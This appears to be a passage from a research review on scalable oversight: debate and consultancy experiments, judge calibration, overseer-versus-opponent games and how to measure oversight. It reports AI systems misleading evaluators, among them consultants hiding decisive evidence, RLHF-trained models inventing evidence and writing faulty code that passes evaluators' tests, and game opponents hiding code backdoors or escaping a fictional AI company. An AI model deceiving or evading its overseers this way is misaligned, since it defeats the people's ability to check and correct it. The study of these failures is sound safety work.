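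Judges were overconfident in the 90–100% range in all four conditions. In human debates, when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, they were underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy.

Some of these mistakes look fixable. In a third of their mistakes in human debates, judges stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters couldn't respond to their final reasoning. In consultancy, the most common problem was that a dishonest consultant hid the decisive evidence (52% of mistakes). More practice for judges won't necessarily solve that, because a more skilled consultant would hide the evidence better.

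Michael and colleagues also explain why calibration matters to debate. If a question requires arguments too complicated for the judge to follow, they hope the judge will remain unsure, so that the debate fails without misleading anyone. This won't work if judges become confident when they shouldn't be.

### Stronger debaters and stronger consultants

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. The researchers selected 21 human judges who had agreed with other judges and given good explanations. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

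Judges' Brier scores were lower (better) in debate, which Khan and colleagues describe as better calibration. But Brier scores also fall when judges are right more often. A perfectly calibrated judge who always gives the same confidence would score 0.17 at 78% accuracy and 0.11 at 88%. The calibration curves are more informative and show that judges in debates were underconfident. Michael and colleagues had found overconfidence, but Khan and colleagues didn't let judges state more than 95% confidence, which ruled out the near-certain mistakes that had hurt calibration so much in the earlier study.

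The judges' confidence was useful for deciding which judgements to check. In debates without judge questions, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. If a company checked only the other 35%, it would still miss about a third of the mistakes.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the AIs were, mostly using AI judges. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In a debate, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. A consultant with the wrong answer has no opponent, so greater persuasiveness makes its errors harder to spot. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated, which gives some support to the debate result.

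The AI judges' confidence was a poor proxy for people's. Given the same transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident, whereas people had been underconfident.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 rather than unread stories because people already have opinions about the disease. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on it and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant. The judges' final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

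Judges' Brier scores were 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. The difference in accuracy can explain only a small part of this gap, because judges who always stated a confidence equal to their accuracy, about 70% with debate and 60% with consultancy, would have scored 0.21 and 0.24. The rest of the gap means that judges' confidence was a much better guide to correctness after a debate. Judges were still overconfident with both protocols, especially above 80%, and their score after debates was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

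Consultancy especially harmed people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56%. When they were wrong both before and after the session, their confidence still rose with debaters, but by about half as much as with a consultant (9.9% versus 20.0%).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Each person chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through one debate or consultancy, and answered again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

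| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Average confidence before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 17 → 10 points | 6 → 25 points |

The consultant made people much more confident but no more accurate. Debate raised both confidence and accuracy, but accuracy rose more, so overconfidence shrank. After the debates, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. With the consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

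However, the average hides how overconfident some people remained after hearing both sides. People who started with a true general belief ended up close to calibrated, at 70% accuracy and 66% confidence. People who started with a false one improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, but their confidence rose to 70%. An evaluator who misunderstands how a system works might likewise leave a debate better informed but far too confident.

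Carro and colleagues report that highly confident judgements were more reliable. Among people who had read a debate, some of whom then discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those whose confidence was 85 or more. This highly confident group was still overconfident by at least ten points. It made up 27.6% of roughly 220 people, or about 60 judgements, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%.

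The comparison between the protocols is also uncertain. With groups of 92 and 80 people, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. The confidence ratings ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so they aren't strictly probabilities. Someone with no idea which of two statements is true has a 50% chance of being right but might well give a rating of 10, so the true overconfidence may be larger than the table shows.

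AI judges responded differently from people. When the researchers gave them no beliefs to adopt, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so there were fewer mistakes for a debate to correct and more chances for it to turn a right answer wrong.

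### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

In all these human studies, the consultant was wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. A judge who always believes such a consultant will be right 50% of the time, while one who always believes a good model might be right 90% of the time. So even if judges are ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, they may still be less accurate than the model's own answer.

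Researchers still have reasons to use consultancy. Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case of training on human approval, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound truthful. An even split also gives both protocols the same starting odds and provides enough wrong answers to study. A model's usual accuracy is also little reassurance if the concern is that it deceives people on the questions that matter most.

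But the objection is more serious for calibration than for accuracy. Suppose a consultant's arguments always leave the judge 80% sure of the consultant's answer. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge is 30 points overconfident. If the same consultant chose its own answers and was right 85% of the time, the judge would be 5 points underconfident, despite behaving identically. We therefore can't infer how well calibrated people are when they use an ordinary assistant from the poor calibration that researchers have found in consultancy.

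Kenton and colleagues addressed the objection by also testing open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, one debater defends the model's own choice and the other has to oppose it. The researchers used AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions with images. Ordinary debate beat ordinary consultancy throughout. It consistently beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see.

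The open versions show whether a protocol amplifies the model's mistakes. Open consultancy did, because judges were about as convinced when the model had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Training on those verdicts would reward the model's wrong answers as well as its correct ones. In open debate, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

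This trade-off can make debate look worse on accuracy even when it provides better oversight. Suppose a model is right on 88 questions out of 100. With open consultancy, a judge accepts 84 of the right answers and rejects 2 of the 12 wrong ones, for 86 correct verdicts. With open debate, the judge accepts 79 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, for 85 correct verdicts. The judge catches three times as many errors with debate, despite making one fewer correct verdict. In the actual experiments, open consultancy was more accurate on the tasks with a hidden text, and the two were about equal on the other tasks for the strongest judge.

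*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with open consultancy, again using AI judges. One model proposes and defends a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic can agree or disagree. The judge sees the whole problem. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. With debate, these scores were 7 to 16 points higher in three of five model pairings and no better in the other two. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower.

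Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairings where debate failed, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. People might also check less and feel more certain once they know that a critic has looked, though this experiment recorded only verdicts, not confidence. On the programming problems, adding another consultant did not help as much as adding a critic. Later rounds also added nothing to the critic's opening message, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit without a full debate.

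No study appears to show human judges doing better with debate than with open consultancy using a frontier model. The nearest test is the chat experiment in *Confirmation bias*, which wasn't a full debate because neither side replied to the other. Reading an older model's arguments for both sides helped people catch its errors but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall. The fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues also got no clear benefit from reading opposing arguments.

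Even these comparisons may make debate look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* notes that the original proposal for open consultancy included training the adviser to be as convincing as possible, and that the experiments left this training out. A trained adviser would be harder for debate to beat, and probably more like a commercial model trained on people's approval.

A proper human test would need many judgements. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions, and debate doubles the share of those errors that people catch from 20% to 40%. Detecting that improvement reliably would take about 80 wrong answers per protocol, or 800 judgements for each and 1,600 in total. This is feasible, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in their project. Researchers could use fewer judgements if they added extra wrong answers, but this might make people more suspicious than they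 would be at work.

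## Does oversight get worse as models outgrow their evaluators?

A better model makes fewer errors, so a test of how many errors people catch needs more judgements. The scarcity of errors also limits what an evaluator can contribute. The worry that oversight weakens as models improve combines three claims:

- People catch a smaller share of the model's errors.
- People add less to the result, and may even make it worse.
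- People become more overconfident about the outputs they accept.

Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose an evaluator checks yes-or-no answers from three successive models and is always 95% confident in the answers they accept.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are right | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong answers the evaluator overrides | 60% | 40% | 20% |
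| Right answers the evaluator overrides | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Final answers that are right | 84.0% | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 90.0% | 96.8% | 99.2% |

The evaluator catches a falling share of the errors, and improves the first model's results by 4 points but makes the other two models' results worse. Yet the evaluator goes from 5 points overconfident about accepted answers to 4 points underconfident.

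Average overconfidence about accepted answers can't exceed the share of them that are wrong, because confidence stops at 100%. So it must become small as a model approaches perfection on a fixed set of tasks. But people give better models harder work. If each new model is right 90% of the time on that work, errors stay as common as before and probably become harder to spot. All three claims could then be true.

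### When overriding the model helps

Suppose the AI is right with probability $a$, and the evaluator overrides a share $h$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, so the pair's accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)h$$

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

$$(1-a)h > af$$

If the evaluator overrides half of the errors, $f$ must stay below 33% when the AI is right 60% of the time. The limit falls to 5.6% when the AI is right 90% of the time and to 0.51% when it is right 99% of the time. In general, $h/f$ must exceed the odds that the AI is right, so an evaluator checking a 99% accurate AI must be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

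This condition weights all mistakes equally. If accepting a faulty output does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the left-hand side is 20 times larger. An evaluator who catches half of the errors of a 99% accurate AI could then reject up to 10% of its sound outputs and still do more good than harm.

### Models that learn to win approval

The best evidence that people can become worse at catching errors comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve, to train two small models. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs.

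The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One learned from people's ratings of arguments on the same task, and the other from users' general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on tests like these.

Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The table compares both groups' judgements of each model before and after RLHF.

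| | Questions, task-specific feedback | Questions, general feedback | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the increase. The $h$ in the override condition fell from about 70% to 52% on programming.

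Evaluators' comments and the models' outputs suggest why. The question-answering model became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540).

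However, the models became more persuasive without becoming more capable. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiment therefore shows that training on flawed approval is dangerous, but it doesn't show that greater capability by itself weakens oversight.

The evidence on overconfidence is weaker. On the passage questions, evaluators labelled more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence after the training. On programming, the increase came mainly at 75%. But the payments didn't reward honest confidence. A student judging a program with full confidence earned $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one, compared with $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. Someone with an even chance of being right could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for saying they were unsure. The researchers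 warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities.

No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the closest later result, in which RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace tasks, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements). This supports the idea that approval can rise while honesty falls, but not the experiment's finding that evaluators miss more errors.

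### When the experts are wrong

More recent models can be right where the experts are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 of the final answers right.

The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The model's answers matched the solutions once the experts had corrected them.

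Anyone who had trusted the original solutions would have rejected several right answers to catch one wrong one. When a model gets 49 out of 50 right, a single mistaken rejection cancels the benefit of catching its only error. This supports the second claim, that people add less to the result, at least if they override the model whenever they disagree with it. Chandra and colleagues did better by treating each disagreement as a reason to recheck both solutions. That approach can't reveal a mistake that the model and the expert share, because it produces no disagreement.

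The errors also seem to become harder to spot as models improve. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, for example, used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime in a four-dimensional problem. The errors that Claude Opus 5.5 made with web access were subtler. In one, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data in the question. If this pattern is general, $h$ will tend to fall with each generation of models. But the researchers didn't test how many of these errors an expert would catch without a reference answer.

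People still contributed by choosing and framing the problems. In the researchers' experience, current models lack physicists' sense of which problems are interesting and struggle to switch to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. People may therefore add less by checking calculations and more by deciding which ones to do, and these override rates don't measure that second contribution.

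### Twice the code, with less review

At work, evaluators also have to keep up with the volume of output. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

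The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares shifted over the same period as the tripling, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

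But reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers also weren't noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features.

These results have several possible explanations. The AI may have written better code, the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or faults may have gone unnoticed, so developers never undid them. Growth in the total number of pull requests can also lower the share that are reverts. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and problems with maintaining the code.

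The company's experience is therefore some evidence that less human checking doesn't always produce visibly worse results. It doesn't show how many faults reviewers caught or how confident they were when they approved a change. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, perhaps because reviewers had good reason to trust the automated review or because they lacked time.

### Games between an AI and its overseer

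*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) is an attempt to measure directly how oversight changes as the ability gap between models and their overseers grows. AI models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat the oversight.

| Game | Opponent's aim | Overseer's aim | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate the villagers without being identified | Identify the opponent and vote them out | 13.5% |
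| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Pick the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a working program | Spot it when auditing the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

The gap is in Elo points, a rating system from chess. If an overseer has rating $E_G$ in a particular game and an opponent has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

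$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers estimated models' general ability from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and then measured how skill in each game rose with general ability. The 400-point gap in the table is in general ability, and the resulting gap in skill at a particular game can be larger or smaller.

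The success rates assume the best possible chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability. If overseers and opponents of equal general ability are evenly matched, overseeing a model 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. If overseers have a 400-point advantage in the game at equal general ability, the rates are 50% in one step and 58% in two.

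Debate's 51.7% is also barely above chance, since a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The low success rates don't mean that oversight has to get worse with every generation. If an overseer with general ability $g$ faces an opponent who is $\Delta$ points more capable, the fitted lines imply that the overseer's advantage in the game is

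$$\text{constant} + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_H\,\Delta$$

where $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the number of points that overseers and opponents gain in the game for each point of general ability. If both sides improve and the gap between them stays the same, oversight gets better whenever $m_G$ is larger than $m_H$. That was the case in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Debate, stronger debaters were no better at winning, which fits the earlier finding that persuasiveness helps the truthful side more. But if the overseer stays the same while the opponent improves, the overseer's advantage shrinks by $m_H$ for every point. An unaided person is in this position.

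Backdoor Code was the exception, as opponents there gained more from general ability than overseers did. Stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but they weren't better at disguising a working one. The overseers' falling success rate therefore partly reflects the opponents' programming ability rather than better deception.

These estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that each step in a chain is independent of the others and that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. All the overseers were AIs, and the researchers told the opponents to behave badly instead of training them to. The rates are better evidence about what determines success than about the chance that people could control a real system. The researchers recorded only who won each game, so the results can't show whether overseers became overconfident.

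### Assistants that make the same mistakes

An improving assistant helps less if its errors become more like those of the model it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

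$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose a model and an assistant each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions rather than 1%, and the assistant misses 55% of the model's errors rather than 10%.

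This overlap also makes the pair overconfident. An answer that both models give is right 99% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 94% of the time when κ is 0.5. An evaluator who treats the assistant's agreement as independent evidence would then be 5 points too confident. The same kind of double counting can arise when the evaluator's own judgement adds nothing to the model's.

The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each possible answer. The researchers used it to compare 130 models on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

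The researchers also had nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

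These are correlations, so similarity may not have caused the higher grades. The comparison across 130 models matched each model with others of similar accuracy, whereas an oversight assistant may be much weaker than the model it checks. Goel and colleagues caution that multiple-choice tests may not reflect how models perform when they write freely.

People may still notice different problems than models do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Adding a person to an AI panel may therefore contribute more than adding another AI, even if the person finds fewer errors.

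### Why oversight might keep up

One reason for optimism is that checking work is often easier than producing it. A person who cannot solve a hard sudoku can still verify a completed grid. Similarly, an evaluator who cannot write a program can still test it by running it on an input with a known answer.

If sound programs never fail the test, $f$ is zero and rejecting a program that fails it always helps, however accurate the model is. An evaluator could satisfy the override condition by rejecting programs only on evidence like this. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a model can learn to write faulty programs that pass the tests people tend to run, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows. Easy checks can therefore keep an evaluator from making things worse, but they don't ensure that the evaluator catches most errors.

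Models may also be improving fastest where checking is easiest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can often verify an answer, and cautions that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. People may still be ahead on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

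Models haven't overtaken people on such tasks, so people may still catch many errors. But an AI assistant that judges arguments poorly can't help much, and the lack of an automatic check will matter more as models improve.

The other reason for optimism is that assistants get better too. In the study of reviews for Nature-family papers, 81.8% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were correct. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials of AI feedback at two computer-science conferences, in which 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. They had presumably already checked their own work, so the AI found problems that experts had missed.

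A better assistant won't necessarily make the human-AI pair better. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment stopped benefiting from quoted evidence once they got better at the task. The evaluator also has to decide when to believe the assistant, which becomes another oversight problem if the assistant is more capable than the evaluator.

### Testing one protocol across model generations

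No one appears to have tested the same oversight protocol on people across several generations of models. Comparing separate studies can't settle the question, because the tasks, participants and interfaces change along with the models.

In a pilot productivity study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up the same program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An oversight study could use a similar design, randomly assigning evaluators to check outputs from different model generations with the same instructions, time limits and pay.

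Such a study would need to vary the assistant separately from the model under review. If people catch fewer of a new model's errors with an old assistant but recover with a new one, assistants are keeping up. If they do no better with the new assistant, the first claim would be much stronger.

Each claim also needs its own comparison:

- To show that people catch fewer errors, $h$ would have to fall from one generation to the next. Looking separately at questions that both generations got wrong would show whether the errors had become more convincing or the questions had simply become harder.
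- To show that people add less, the difference between $(1-a)h$ and $af$ would have to shrink. If it fell below zero, people would be lowering accuracy.
- To show growing overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy on accepted outputs would have to widen. The most informative comparison would use tasks on which each generation is equally accurate, because on easy tasks a nearly perfect model leaves little room for overconfidence.

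The study would have to be large, because reliably detecting a fall in $h$ from 50% to 40% would take about 385 wrong answers per generation. Collecting that many would require 3,850 judgements for a model that is right 90% of the time and 38,500 for one that is right 99% of the time. At ten minutes each, 38,500 judgements would take more than 6,400 hours.

Measuring $f$ is just as hard. If evaluators overrode 5 of 1,000 right answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. For a 99% accurate model and an evaluator who catches half of its errors, that range includes rates at which the evaluator's overrides raise overall accuracy and rates at which they lower it.

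Longer tasks would raise the cost further. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. Part of the problem is the cost of human comparisons. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. An oversight study would also have to pay its evaluators.

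The reference answers would also need to be more reliable than the models. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, the answer key is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. About two-thirds of the model's apparent errors would be errors in the key. An evaluator who accepted the model's correct answers in those cases would be scored as missing errors, so $h$ would appear to fall even if people were checking as well as before. Researchers would have to recheck the key wherever it disagreed with the model, as the physicists did, and also in a sample of cases where the two agreed.

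## Can the measure be used where nobody knows the right answer?

Rechecking the answer key works only if experts can eventually tell who is right. They may not be able to for some of the outputs that matter most, such as a long research plan or a model's account of its own goals. The obvious approach is to measure the pair on tasks with known answers and then argue that the result carries over to tasks without them. Making that argument is much harder than taking the measurements, which mostly requires care and money.

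### A procedure for tasks with known answers

Suppose a developer wants to know how well engineers with an AI assistant can review a new model's code. It could proceed as follows:

1. Draw the outputs from the work the model will really do, and give evaluators their usual tools and deadlines. Have experts look for faults in the same outputs with far more time.
2. Plant some outputs with known faults, because a good model makes too few natural mistakes to show what evaluators miss.
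3. Ask evaluators how likely each output is to be sound before they see the assistant's comments, and again afterwards.
4. Calculate how simple deference would have scored.
5. Report the results separately for the outputs the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

Asking evaluators for a first opinion can make them more careful, so a randomly chosen share of them should give only a final judgement. If the two groups' final judgements differ, those from the group that gave no first opinion are the better guide to ordinary work.

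The chat experiment in *Confirmation bias* shows why it helps to record confidence both before and after a conversation. Accuracy alone shows only that participants did slightly worse than they would have by simply deferring to the model. Their probabilities also show how the chat changed their confidence. It typically multiplied their odds on the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. The conversations therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but also made them more confident in the wrong ones.

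### How many judgements it takes

Finding no faults among the pair's confident acceptances doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent acceptances is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is about 1% with 300 clean acceptances and about 0.1% with 3,000. Each fault found raises the number of acceptances needed to reach a given bound.

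| Faulty outputs among the confident acceptances | Acceptances needed to show a rate below 1% | Acceptances needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 3 | about 770 | about 7,750 |

Only acceptances above the confidence threshold count. If evaluators confidently accept 60% of what they review, getting 3,000 acceptances takes 5,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is more than 800 hours, and paying the experts is an additional cost.

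The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. If ten evaluators supply 30 acceptances each and some of them are much more careless than others, the 300 acceptances might carry only as much information as 120 independent ones. The bound would then be about 2.5% instead of 1%. Recruiting many evaluators who each judge a few outputs is better than recruiting a few who each judge many.

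At very low error rates, slips in entering answers start to matter. Participants in the chat experiment made 768 final judgements, and in at least four of them they seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. That is about 0.5%, five times the error rate that the 3,000-acceptance test is meant to rule out.

Planted faults can reduce the cost. Imagine that 2% of a model's real outputs are faulty, and that evaluators confidently accept 30% of planted faults and 90% of sound outputs. The error rate among confident acceptances should then be

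$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.30}{0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.90} \approx 0.7\%$$

With 100 planted faults, the true value behind the 30% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, which puts the error rate between 0.5% and 0.9%. That is fairly precise for so few faults.

But this method depends on planted faults being as hard to spot as real ones, and on the developer knowing how many real ones there are. The real faults that matter most are probably the ones that fooled the experts too. The experiments with cancer-cell images also showed that people become more suspicious when they see many faults, so planted ones should be rare. If one in every 100 outputs had a planted fault, reviewers would have to check 10,000 outputs to see 100 planted faults. A large company could spread these reviews over months of ordinary work.

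### Carrying calibration over to harder tasks

If experts can't judge the outputs, a developer could measure calibration on easier tasks, work out a correction, and apply it to the harder ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this idea on AI judges. They asked 13 models to rate the chance that an answer was correct, on 40 questions in each of eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. They then learned a correction for each judge in one domain and applied it in another.

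The table shows the 448 main tests, which used eight small open models as judges. The uncorrected ratings had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always saying 50%.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Tests in which it made the score worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, learned in one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, learned in one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
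| Temperature scaling, learned in all the other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, learned from 16 answers in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling is like temperature scaling but adjusts the ratings with two numbers instead of one. Corrections fitted in another domain usually helped, partly because the original ratings were so bad. When Afrin and Shihab tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose original ratings were better, Platt scaling fitted in another domain made its Brier score 0.052 worse on average, while fitting it to 16 answers from the new domain improved the score by the same amount.

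A few known answers from the new domain would help a lot, but by assumption nobody has them. Afrin and Shihab prove that without such answers, or some assumption about how the domains are related, no method can guarantee calibration. Suppose a pair rates a new kind of output, and either 25% or 75% of those outputs are sound. If the developer observes the same things in both cases, any correction must give the same number in both, and that number will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

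Calibration doesn't necessarily carry over between domains, even when accuracy is similar. For example, a pair might rate half of the outputs 75% likely to be sound and the other half 25%, and be perfectly calibrated on familiar work. On unfamiliar work, it might give the same ratings equally often, but only 25% of the outputs it rates at 75% are sound, while 75% of those it rates at 25% are. Half of the outputs are sound in both domains, but the calibration error rises from zero to 50 points. In the main tests, the difference in accuracy between domains had a correlation of only 0.25 with how Platt scaling performed, and the 95% interval included zero. When a different model wrote the answers to be judged, the correlation fell to 0.09.

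These results come from AI judges, most of them small, and each test used few questions. People may be better or worse than these judges at recognizing when a question is too hard for them. The nearest human evidence is the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using the same assistant were slightly overconfident on exam questions and slightly underconfident on stories. The experiment had few participants, so it is weak evidence of how far a typical pair's calibration would shift.

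Simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* show that a result can carry over badly to harder tasks. In them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered multiple-choice questions and defended its answers to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could challenge, accept or reject them.

| | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | Humanity's Last Exam (513 harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's first answers that were right | 76% | 19% |
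| Right first answers that Haiku accepted unchanged | 67% | 25% |
| Wrong first answers that Haiku accepted unchanged | 15% | 32% |
| Answers accepted unchanged that were right | 94% | 15% |

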